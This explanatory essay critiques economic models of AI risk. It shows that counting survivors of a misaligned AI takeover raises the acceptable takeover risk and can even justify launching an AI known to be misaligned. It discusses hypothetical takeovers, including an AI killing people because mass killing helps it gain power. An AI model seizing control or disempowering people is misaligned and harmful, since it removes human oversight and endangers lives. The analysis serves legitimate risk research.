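# How a positive payoff for surviving a misaligned AI takeover changes the acceptable risk of catastrophe

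## Why growth models of AI risk give catastrophe a payoff of zero

A few economists and philosophers have modelled the decision whether to develop AI that surpasses human abilities, which might bring enormous gains but might also bring catastrophe. In these models, society can build the AI and, if all goes well, enjoy much faster economic growth or much longer lives, or it can choose not to build it and carry on roughly as it does now. The modellers try wide ranges of values for the gains from success and the probability of catastrophe, but they mostly fix the payoff of catastrophe at zero, the same value they give to being dead.

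A payoff of zero makes sense for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but much less obviously for one in which AI systems take control and leave people alive, which some researchers consider a serious possibility.

### Building or doing without

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) presents one of the simplest versions of the choice. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare can leave growth at its usual 2 percent a year or switch on an AI that raises it to 10 percent. The planner knows that switching on the AI has some probability of killing every human immediately. If they survive that moment, AI poses no further risk to them.

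The gain can also come in years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the roughly 40 years that an average person alive today has left. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider economic growth instead. They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. The gamble in their model is therefore over the goals of the AI that takes charge.

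The status quo value, $W_0$, is expected welfare if nobody builds advanced AI, and the aligned value, $W_A$, is expected welfare if somebody builds it and it serves human interests. The status quo has its own dangers. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a growing literature treats the status quo as perfectly safe.

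In a misaligned takeover, which has probability $p$, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests gain effectively all power. The word "misaligned" is needed because Growiec and Prettner also use "AI takeover" for benevolent takeovers, and the best outcome in their model is a benevolent one.

### How the models add up welfare

Expected welfare is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose $W_A$ is 200, $W_0$ is 150 and a takeover counts as 0. If the probability of takeover is 10 percent, building has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 200 = 180, which is more than the 150 from not building. At 25 percent, both options have an expected welfare of 150. This break-even probability is the risk cutoff, $p^*$. It is called the zero-payoff cutoff when, as here, every takeover is counted as if it had killed everyone.

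Most of the models also discount welfare, giving it less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate ($\rho$) of 3 percent a year, a good year a century from now counts for about 5 percent of a good year today; at 0.2 percent, the lowest rate Growiec and Prettner use, it counts for 82 percent. The rate covers different things in different papers, so 3 percent in one model is not quite the same assumption as 3 percent in another. Bostrom models death separately, so his rate stands for pure impatience. Growiec and Prettner include population growth in theirs, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, include the risk of natural extinction.

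Risk aversion, written $\gamma$ or $\theta$, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones uses the standard formula for the utility of a year lived at consumption $c$:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ the formula is $\bar{u} - 1/c$, so doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, while doubling it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.05. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69. Bostrom applies the same kind of curve to years of life instead of money, reasoning that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

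When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, $\bar{u}$, however high consumption rises. Jones sets $\bar{u}$ to fit evidence on what people will pay to avoid death, which in the United States implies that a year of life is worth around 250,000 dollars, about six times average consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and $\gamma$ is 2, then $\bar{u}$ must be 7, so that a year lived now scores 6 and a year of infinite consumption scores 7. Unlimited wealth can therefore add at most 1 to a year, while death takes away 6. With numbers like these, what happens to people in the bad outcome matters far more than how rich they get in the good one, so it is important to score the bad outcome correctly.

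### What the zero assumes

Jones calls the zero for death "a free normalization", which is true for death because adding the same constant to every outcome never changes which option scores highest. If we add 50 to every outcome in the example above, including death, doing without AI scores 200 and building it at a 10 percent risk scores 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 50 = 230. The margin is still 30. The gap between the payoffs of being dead and being alive can't be chosen freely, which is why Jones needs the evidence on what people pay to stay alive.

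If the takeover's payoff rises from 0 to 50 because people survive it, and the other numbers stay the same, building scores 185 instead of 180 and the margin grows from 30 to 35. Changing the scale neither produces nor removes that difference. Giving a takeover with survivors the same zero as death is therefore a claim about the world. It implies that life under the AI's rule would be worth no more than no life at all, which might be true.

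Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, giving survivors of an AI takeover a utility of zero is a strong assumption. They set the utility of death to zero and the "death-equivalent" level of consumption, at which life is worth no more than being dead, to 1. Present consumption in their simulation is about nine times that level. A score of zero therefore assumes that the AI would permanently hold survivors at about a ninth of present consumption, or in equally bleak conditions. If it left them a third of present consumption, the formula, with the simulation's risk aversion of 1.5, would give each year of their lives about 63 percent of the utility of a year today. (This calculation extends their formula; Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not consider survivors of this kind.) The formula measures only consumption, and fear, grief or the loss of freedom could each make the figure much lower.

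In Jones's model, catastrophe has a payoff of zero because it kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use zero, because they define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". A takeover that leaves people with tolerable lives does not meet that definition, and their model has no other category for it.

Growiec and Prettner's zero is harder to reconcile with their own definition of AI doom, "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", which includes people who are alive but no longer in charge of anything. When they compare welfare with and without a risk of immediate misalignment, they multiply the probability of misalignment by zero because they assume a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. This leaves out the disempowered survivors. The argument for the assumption is that an AI pursuing some other goal would want ever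 more energy, which is finite and which humans also need, and the AI would decide who gets it. But that argument describes the outcome in the limit, and an AI might stop short of the limit if keeping people alive took very little of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has offered estimates on this possibility, which others dispute.

A model can also avoid assigning a payoff to catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, whether or not anyone dies. It reports the probability of catastrophe alongside the value of AI services, without converting one into the other. This avoids the dubious assumption that catastrophe has a payoff of zero, but it leaves open how much risk the services would justify.

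### Four outcomes

With the payoff of a takeover no longer fixed at zero, building advanced AI can end in four ways that deserve separate values.

| Outcome | Value, with death at zero | Usual treatment in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned success | $W_A$ | $W_A$ |
| Takeover that kills everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover that spares some or all people | $W_S$, above zero, for those it spares | 0, or absent |
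| Survival worse than death | $W_S$, below zero | 0, or absent |

The survivor payoff, $W_S$, is the expected welfare of people who survive a takeover. Its contribution depends on $s$, which is either the probability that people survive or the share of them who do. These two readings are interchangeable in the models. Jones notes that a standard planner considers the certain death of 10 percent of the population as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk of dying, but that many people's instincts differ.

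The expected value of a takeover is the probability of survival, $s$, times the survivor payoff, $W_S$. Dividing this by the aligned value, $W_A$, gives the survival credit, $k$, which is the fraction of the aligned value that society can still expect after a takeover. If $s$ is 0.5, $W_S$ is 40 and $W_A$ is 200, a takeover has an expected value of 20 and $k$ is 0.1. The usual models implicitly set $k$ to zero.

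If survival is worse than death, the credit for it is negative, and some models cannot represent this. Growiec and Prettner assign death a utility of zero and require consumption never to fall below the level at which life is worth nothing, so that utility never drops below zero. They list physical and mental suffering in "a dystopian world under TAI rule" among the dangers (TAI, transformative AI, is their term for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people). But a modeller who kept their floor on consumption and added a positive payoff for survivors would leave out every kind of survival that is worse than death.

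### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

Comparing a risk cutoff with the actual risk requires an estimate of the latter, and most available estimates are given as p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer from September 2026, reports that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The article still lists their figures side by side, with 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose figure is for a "catastrophic outcome". Growiec and Prettner list 50 percent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but Axios gives his more recent figure as 10 to 20 percent, and Hinton calls all such numbers wild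 guesses.

Bostrom defines P(doom) more carefully than most. In that paper it means the probability that AI causes human extinction, and a footnote generalizes this to the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom distinguishes both from the probability of misaligned superintelligence, since it is far from certain that everyone would die in that event.

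Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 30 percent and thinks half of takeovers would kill everyone and the rest would kill half of humanity. The forecaster's p(doom) is then 30 percent (takeover), 22.5 percent (expected share killed) or 15 percent (extinction), depending on the definition. None of these fits a model whose only outcomes are extinction and aligned success. Using 30 percent counts survivors of a takeover as dead. If the model uses 15 percent instead, it assigns the remaining 85 percent to aligned success, so people living under a hostile AI are counted as enjoying the full benefits of a friendly one.

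Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century. They build their own version from the probabilities that transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over ($p_2$), that its goals are misaligned from the start ($p_3$), and that an initially aligned AI later fails to correct its goals ($p_4$).

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[\,1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\,\right]$$

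The square bracket is the chance that alignment fails at one stage or the other. If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is about 19 percent. But a planner deciding whether to build the AI needs the risk given that it arrives, which means setting $p_1$ to 1. This doubles the figure to 37.5 percent. Someone could reasonably quote either number as the risk from AI, but only the larger one should be compared with a risk cutoff.

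### Whose welfare counts

How much survivors are worth also depends on whose interests the planner counts. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts those of people whose existence depends on what is done now. The paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

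Suppose an AI seizes power and lets every living person live exactly as long and as well as they would have under an aligned AI, but keeps everything beyond Earth for itself. On the person-affecting view, nothing of value is lost, so the survival credit is 1. On the impersonal view, the people who could have lived in an aligned future also count. If that future would have held a thousand times as many equally good lives as the survivors and their descendants ever get, the credit is 0.001. Rounding this to zero makes little difference, except perhaps when the credit is multiplied by something enormous.

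This is probably the best defence of the zero payoff, and it explains why writers concerned with the very long run are comfortable with it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that groups human extinction and misaligned takeover as "roughly zero-value" outcomes. This grouping is open to dispute even among long-run thinkers. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against concentrating only on existential risk. According to its abstract, that focus would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided in value between the extremely good and the very poor.

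The growth models fall between the two views. Jones's planner counts future generations, unlike the person-affecting view, but discounts them. With a constant population and a discount rate of 3 percent, 95 percent of the weight falls on the next hundred years. Such a planner would greatly value a century of decent life for survivors on Earth, so there is no justification for adopting the impersonal view's payoff of zero. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, only 18 percent of the weight falls within the century, and the long-run case for ignoring survivors regains much of its force.

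A modeller who does count them has to replace the zero with $s \times W_S$. The question is how far this moves the risk cutoff and how much earlier it makes the best launch date for the AI.

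## How a payoff for survivors changes the break-even risk

Once survivors count, a takeover is worth $s\,W_S$, the chance of survival times the survivor payoff, instead of zero. Building advanced AI is then worthwhile when its expected welfare is at least the status quo value:

$$(1-p)\,W_A + p\,s\,W_S \;\ge\; W_0$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $W_A - W_0 \ge p\,(W_A - s\,W_S)$. The left side is the gain from success, compared with doing without AI. The bracket is the loss from a takeover, compared with success, and it shrinks as survival becomes likelier or more comfortable. The risk cutoff is the gain divided by the loss:

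$$p^* = \frac{W_A - W_0}{W_A - s\,W_S}$$

When nobody survives, $s$ is zero and this becomes $1 - W_0/W_A$, which is the cutoff Jones derives for an AI that may kill everyone at once. Dividing the top and bottom by $W_A$ brings in the survival credit, $k = s\,W_S/W_A$:

$$p^* = \frac{1 - W_0/W_A}{1-k} = \frac{\text{zero-payoff cutoff}}{1-k}$$

A credit of $k = 0.5$ therefore doubles the zero-payoff cutoff, and a credit of 0.8 multiplies it by five, though the cutoff cannot exceed 100 percent. If survival is worse than death, $k$ is negative and the cutoff falls. The status quo value affects the zero-payoff cutoff but not the multiplier, so anyone who already has that cutoff needs only an estimate of $k$ to correct it.

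### An example with a small gain

Suppose the status quo is worth 100, aligned AI is worth 110 and life after a takeover is worth 80. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published model. Aligned AI raises welfare by only a tenth, as one would expect when utility has a ceiling. Survivors of a takeover are worse off than people today, but not disastrously so.

| Chance of survival, $s$ | Survival credit, $k$ | Highest acceptable risk of takeover | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
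|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 33.3% | 0% |

At $s = 0.5$, for instance, a takeover has an expected value of 40, which is 70 less than success. The gain from success is 10, so the takeover cutoff is 10/70, or 14.3 percent. The cutoff depends on $s$ and $W_S$ only through their product $s\,W_S$, so an even chance of a life worth 80 raises it as much as a certain life worth 40.

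### When the model accepts any risk

In the table, the takeover cutoff rises to only 33.3 percent when survival is certain, because survivors still have worse lives than they would have had without AI. But if the expected value of a takeover, $s\,W_S$, equals the status quo value, the formula's numerator and denominator are equal and the cutoff is 100 percent. If the expected value is higher still, the formula gives a cutoff above 100 percent, so any probability of takeover, including certainty, is acceptable under the model.

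Suppose the AI shares enough of its medicine with the people it rules to make their lives worth 105 instead of 80. If it is certain to spare everyone, building it yields at least 105 whatever happens, while doing without AI yields 100. A planner who follows the formula would then launch an AI known to be misaligned. If survival is uncertain, the planner would still launch it as long as the chance of survival is at least 95.2 percent (100/105).

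The condition can also be written as $k \ge W_0/W_A$, so it is easy to check against a published cutoff. If the zero-payoff cutoff is 9.1 percent, the credit must reach 90.9 percent for every level of takeover risk to be acceptable, but if the cutoff is 90 percent, a credit of 10 percent is enough. So when a model assigns an enormous value to success, a payoff to survivors of only a small fraction of that value removes the limit on takeover risk.

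Safety work still has value. Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of $W_A - s\,W_S$. In the example, that is 1.1 if takeovers kill everyone and 0.05 if they leave everyone alive with lives worth 105. In the second case, the planner would still prefer an aligned AI but would no longer require a particular level of safety before building AI.

Jones also obtains a cutoff of 100 percent, in a case where AI makes consumption infinite and utility has no ceiling. The aligned value is then infinite, so any chance of it outweighs the status quo, though the planner still refuses if extinction is certain. With a large enough survivor payoff, the planner accepts even if takeover is certain, and the aligned value can be modest.

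Growiec and Prettner have published the closest equivalent of the survivor term. They consider an AI that starts out aligned, fails to correct its goals and kills everyone $T$ years after taking over. They give this outcome a positive value, $W_B$, for the years of fast growth that people enjoy before then. If we leave out their separate risk of immediate extinction, the break-even probability of the delayed failure is $(W_A - W_0)/(W_A - W_B)$, which is the formula above with $W_B$ in place of $s\,W_S$.

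Growiec and Prettner also report cases that meet the accept-any-risk condition. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 5 percent and AI-driven growth of 10 percent a year, their planner tolerates at most a 12.9 percent risk of immediate extinction. If extinction would come after 50 years instead, the planner prefers to build the AI however likely extinction is. On those settings, the planner prefers half a century of rapid growth followed by everyone's death to an endless future of ordinary growth. This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1 percent, the same planner accepts at most a 53 percent chance of the delayed extinction.

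Their term differs from a survivor payoff because nobody survives the catastrophe. Bostrom comes closer to the idea. He says the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%" because such an AI might not kill everyone, but his equations do not include survivors.

### Takeover risk and extinction risk

A planner who expects most people to survive a takeover accepts more risk of takeover (the second-to-last column of the table) but less risk of extinction (the last column).

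The probability of extinction is $p(1-s)$, the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. At the break-even point this equals

$$p^*(1-s) = \frac{(W_A - W_0)(1-s)}{W_A - s\,W_S}$$

If life after a takeover were as good as life under aligned AI, $W_S$ would equal $W_A$ and the expression would stay at 9.1 percent for every value of $s$. The planner would care only about the chance of dying, because survivors would lose nothing from the takeover. When $W_S$ is below $W_A$, the expression falls as $s$ rises.

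At the break-even risk, the expected loss from a takeover, measured against aligned success, equals the gain from success, which is 10. Extinction is a loss of 110 and survival under a misaligned AI is a loss of 30. At $s = 0.9$, the break-even takeover risk is 26.3 percent. This consists of a 2.6 percent chance of extinction, which adds 2.9 to the expected loss, and a 23.7 percent chance of living under the AI, which adds the other 7.1. The planner accepts less risk of extinction because the risk of disempowerment now accounts for most of the acceptable loss, not because the planner has become more afraid of extinction.

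This matters when comparing a cutoff with a forecast. According to Growiec and Prettner, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Suppose we treat that 3 percent as the chance that building the AI kills everyone, and assume that 90 percent of takeovers spare everyone. The corrected cutoff in the example is 26.3 percent, so 3 percent looks very safe.

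But the 3 percent already leaves out the takeovers that people survive, so comparing it with the takeover cutoff of 26.3 percent counts the survivors twice, once in lowering the forecast and again in raising the cutoff. If a tenth of takeovers kill everyone, a 3 percent risk of extinction implies a 30 percent risk of takeover, which is above that cutoff. Equivalently, 3 percent is above the extinction cutoff of 2.6 percent. Building has an expected welfare of 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 72 = 98.6, less than the 100 from not building.

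Even the uncorrected cutoff of 9.1 percent would have led to the wrong conclusion here. Comparing an extinction forecast with the zero-payoff cutoff is reliable only if survivors do as well as they would under aligned AI.

Estimates of p(doom) that follow Bostrom's definition should be compared with the extinction cutoff, while Growiec and Prettner's version is closer to a takeover probability. If a forecaster doesn't define p(doom), readers can't tell which cutoff to use.

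### Why small changes in s matter more near the top

The takeover cutoff rises slowly at first and then quickly as the chance of survival, $s$, increases. In the example, raising $s$ from 0 to 10 percent adds 0.7 percentage points to the cutoff. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 1.8 points, and going from 90 to 100 percent adds 7. This happens because $s$ is in the denominator. Each increase takes the same amount off the loss from a takeover, but that amount is a larger share of the loss when less of it remains. An error of a few points in $s$ can therefore seriously distort the cutoff for someone optimistic about survival, though it matters little for a pessimist.

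The curve also means that averaging cutoffs overstates the acceptable risk when $s$ is uncertain. Suppose one theory of AI motivation implies that nobody would survive a takeover, another implies a 90 percent chance of survival, and both seem equally plausible. The cutoffs are 9.1 percent under the first theory and 26.3 percent under the second. Their average, 17.7 percent, is too high a risk to accept.

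Expected welfare depends on the average chance of survival, which is 45 percent. At that value a takeover is worth 36 and the cutoff is 10/74, or 13.5 percent. Accepting a 17.7 percent risk, the average of the two theories' cutoffs, gives an expected welfare of 90.5 if the pessimistic theory is right and 103.3 if the optimistic one is right. These average 96.9, which is below the 100 available without AI. Because the cutoff curves upward as $s$ rises, averaging cutoffs always gives too high an answer when $s$ is uncertain and survivors have lives worth living.

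### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the planner decides once whether to build, without learning anything more about $s$. Suppose the risk of takeover is 15 percent and the two theories of AI motivation are still equally plausible. A planner who has to decide now should refuse, because building yields 98.9 and refusing yields 100. If research could first settle which theory was correct, the planner could refuse under the pessimistic theory and get 100, or build under the optimistic one and get 104.3. The average is about 102, so the research is worth about 2, a fifth of the gain from success. Bostrom similarly argues that when safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is a policy that responds to their results. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, so the research would have to come before the launch.

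Comparing the AI with $W_0$ also assumes that a planner who declines to build gets the status quo. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI race in which no credible coordination is possible. In such a race, someone else might build the AI anyway. Refusing would then lead to a similar gamble under another developer's control, and the comparison with $W_0$ would be irrelevant.

Expected-value reasoning is more contentious. The formula treats a 9.1 percent risk of extinction as just as acceptable as a 26.3 percent risk of a takeover with a 90 percent chance of survival. Some people would find the extinction risk worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest this may be because births can replace individuals who die, but humanity can't recover if everyone dies. They also suggest that an extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate in their model.

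Suppose the planner instead scores extinction at −50, to count the loss of humanity as a whole on top of the individual deaths. The cutoff when nobody survives drops from 9.1 to 6.3 percent. It then matters whether $s$ is the probability that everyone survives or the share of people who survive. An even chance that everyone survives gives a cutoff of 10.5 percent, because extinction is still possible. If the AI is certain to spare half of humanity, extinction never happens and the cutoff stays at 14.3 percent. A planner who cared about the unfairness of sacrificing half the population might well prefer the even chance.

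In *full speed ahead*, a critique of Bostrom's approach, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that a model of this kind could realistically capture people's true preferences. He also calls it paternalism to override those preferences for the sake of radical life extension at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. A survivor payoff doesn't answer this more basic objection, because it changes the gamble that the planner takes on everyone's behalf, but they still haven't agreed to it.

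The formula also treats $p$, $s$ and $W_S$ as independent, so that their averages can be multiplied together, but they may well be linked. An AI that cares a little about people might be more likely to spare them and also treat them better. Suppose half of takeovers would be by an AI that gives people a 90 percent chance of survival and a life worth 100, and the other half by one that gives them a 10 percent chance and a life worth 60. The average chance of survival is still 50 percent and the average payoff for survivors is still 80, but the expected value of a takeover is 48 rather than 40, and the cutoff rises from 14.3 to 16.1 percent. If the two payoffs were swapped, so that the AI that spared more people kept them in worse conditions, the cutoff would be 12.8 percent.

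A link between $p$ and $s$ can have a larger effect, because survival chances count only in worlds where a takeover happens. If alignment turns out to be hard, AI might be both more likely to take over and less likely to spare anyone. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of takeover is 4 percent and the chance of surviving one is 90 percent. If it is hard, the risk is 20 percent and the chance of survival is 10 percent. The average takeover risk is then 12 percent and the average survival chance is 50 percent, which gives a cutoff of 14.3 percent, so building looks acceptable. But most takeovers happen when alignment is hard, so the chance of surviving a takeover is only 23 percent. At that value the cutoff is about 11 percent, which is below the 12 percent risk, so the planner should refuse to build.

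The link could also run the other way, with people more likely to survive a takeover where one is more likely to happen. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists, as one reason an AI might kill people, that strategies involving mass killing might be more effective at gaining power. Strong human defences could then make takeovers less likely but more deadly. Growiec and Prettner also allow for people handing over power voluntarily, to save money or keep up with competitors, in which case a takeover might be very likely and need no violence. If the survival chances in the example are swapped, so that people usually survive in the riskier world, the cutoff rises to 20.5 percent.

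Jones also notes that the AI most capable of transforming living standards seems the most likely to cause a catastrophe, so success is less probable where it would be worth most. If an AI worth 118 carries a 20 percent risk of takeover, an AI worth 102 carries a 4 percent risk, and the two are equally likely, the average aligned value is still 110 and the average risk is still 12 percent. With an independent survival chance of 50 percent, the expected welfare of building falls from 101.6 to 101.0. The correction is small here but grows with the difference between the two aligned values.

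## Jones's model of growth and extinction, with survivors added

In the simplest of Jones's models, the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Consumption grows at a rate $g$ while the AI is on, and each year of use carries a risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, consumption per person has risen from $c_0$ to $c = c_0e^{gT}$, and the probability that the world has survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. To keep things simple, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that if people survive they consume the higher amount forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

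$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Population size and the discount rate scale this up or down but don't affect the best choice of $T$.

Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones compares the two by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption, $v(c) = u(c)/[u'(c)\,c]$. An extra year of AI costs $\delta\,v(c)$ in expected lives and brings $g$ in extra consumption, so the planner switches the AI off when

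$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

In the United States today, $v$ is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. The AI therefore runs until $v$ reaches $g/\delta$.

Jones sets growth at 10 percent a year and tries annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he says are "completely made up". At 1 percent, the AI runs until $v$, the value of life, reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, this requires a 55-fold rise in consumption, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, the value of life rises much faster, so a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough. The AI then runs for 4.5 years, and the total risk is about 4 percent.

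At an annual risk of 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is only 5. The value of life already exceeds that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever $\gamma$ is. The highest annual risk at which the planner would turn it on is 10/6, or 1.67 percent.

These results depend on the assumption that the economy doesn't grow without the AI. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’*, lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year once the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and an annual risk of 1 percent, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

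### Survivors in the simple model

Now suppose that a takeover leaves each person with a chance $s$ of surviving, and that a survivor's life has a yearly utility of $u_S$. The annual risk $\delta$ becomes the risk of takeover rather than extinction, and expected welfare is proportional to

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c) + \left(1-e^{-\delta T}\right)s\,u_S$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the new stopping condition:

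$$\frac{u(c) - s\,u_S}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The only change to Jones's model is that the planner subtracts what people can still expect after a takeover from what they would otherwise lose. Jones doesn't consider survivors, so the results below are not his.

Suppose half of people survive a takeover and live forever on half of today's consumption, however rich they were before it. With logarithmic utility, a year of such a life has a utility of 5.31, compared with 6 for a year today. Since only half of people survive, the expected utility after a takeover is 2.65. At today's consumption, the left side of the condition therefore falls from 6 to 3.35. That is below 5, so the planner now turns on the AI that carries an annual risk of 2 percent. The optimal time to run it is 16.5 years, with a 28 percent chance of takeover.

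| Risk aversion, $\gamma$ | Annual risk | Best run, no survivors | Total risk, no survivors | Best run, half survive | Takeover risk, half survive | Extinction risk, half survive* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1% | 40.0 years | 33.0% | 66.5 years | 48.6% | 24.3% |
| 1 (log) | 2% | never on | 0% | 16.5 years | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 8.9 years | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 2% | never on | 0% | 2.9 years | 5.6% | 2.8% |
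| 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2% | never on | 0% | 1.3 years | 2.5% | 1.3% |

*Reading $s$ as a 50 percent chance that everyone survives.

With $\gamma = 2$ or 3 and an annual risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for about twice as long and accepts nearly twice the takeover risk, while the extinction risk hardly changes. In the rows for an annual risk of 2 percent, the planner instead goes from accepting no risk of extinction to accepting some.

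But in those rows, the 2 percent is the annual risk of takeover. If it is instead the annual risk of extinction, as in Jones's paper, and only half of takeovers kill everyone, then the annual takeover risk is 4 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner turns the AI on only if that risk is below 10/3.35, or 2.99 percent, so the planner again never turns it on. Whether adding survivors overturns Jones's result therefore depends on whether the forecaster's 2 percent was a risk of takeover or of extinction.

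If everyone were certain to survive a takeover and keep today's consumption, the planner would turn the AI on at any annual risk, since a takeover at the very start would leave no one worse off. But the planner still wouldn't run the AI forever. With $\gamma = 2$ and an annual risk of 2 percent, the best run is only 18 years. By then consumption has risen sixfold, and a takeover would take all of that gain away.

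### The one-off gamble and longer lives

Jones's richer model adds ordinary deaths to the one-off choice between 2 percent growth without AI and 10 percent growth with it. People die at a rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and a successful AI might halve that rate. If today's consumption and population are both 1, and $r$ is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate, welfare is

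$$U = \frac{\bar{u}}{r} - \frac{1}{(\gamma-1)\left[r+(\gamma-1)g\right]}$$

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling from the start. The second is the loss from starting below that ceiling, which shrinks as growth speeds up.

With $\gamma = 2$, the ceiling is 7, and $r$ is 2 percent under Jones's settings. The status quo is worth 350 − 25 = 325, and AI-driven growth raises this to 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Because the gain is small, the planner accepts at most a 4.9 percent risk of extinction. Even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would raise welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

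If the AI also halves the death rate, $r$ falls to 1.5 percent, welfare rises to 458, and the cutoff jumps to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

To add survivors, suppose again that half of people survive on half of today's consumption, with no growth and today's death rate. With $\gamma = 2$, a survivor's year is worth 5, so the survivor payoff is 5/0.02 = 250, and the expected value of a takeover is 125. The general formula gives the cutoffs.

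| Risk aversion, $\gamma$ | Death rate if AI succeeds | Jones's cutoff | Takeover cutoff if half survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 1% | 35.0% | 46.5% |
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 0.5% | 57.2% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 29.0% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 26.5% | 35.9% |

For a cautious planner ($\gamma = 2$), adding survivors multiplies the cutoff by at most 1.6, while medical advances that halve the death rate multiply it by six.

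The two can also combine, because a misaligned AI might share its medicine. Suppose survivors still live on half of today's consumption but die at half today's rate. With $\gamma = 2$, the survivor payoff is then 5/0.015 = 333, above the 325 from doing without AI. If survival were certain, the planner would launch the AI even knowing that it would take over. The planner would give up half of everyone's consumption, all future growth and human control of the world in exchange for a life expectancy of 200 years.

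That is hard to believe, and it comes partly from how Jones's planner counts people. The birth rate stays fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster and total welfare rises. Jones checks that this does not explain his own result. In a world with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent. But survivors might have far fewer children than people today, and for this planner a birth rate one percentage point lower is as bad as a death rate one percentage point higher. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) shows how much population growth matters with an example where AI brings infinite growth and doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's original version.

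Less discounting makes the effect of medicine extreme. Jones also tries a case in which $r$ is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, because AI lowers the death rate. If the AI also brings infinite consumption, the cutoff with $\gamma = 2$ is 91 percent. If survivors of a takeover had the same low death rate and half of today's consumption, a 12 percent chance of being spared would be enough to make any takeover risk acceptable. This result comes from a half-point change in the death rate, which makes the future count eleven times as much, so the result is probably better evidence of a problem with the settings than of a good reason to launch.

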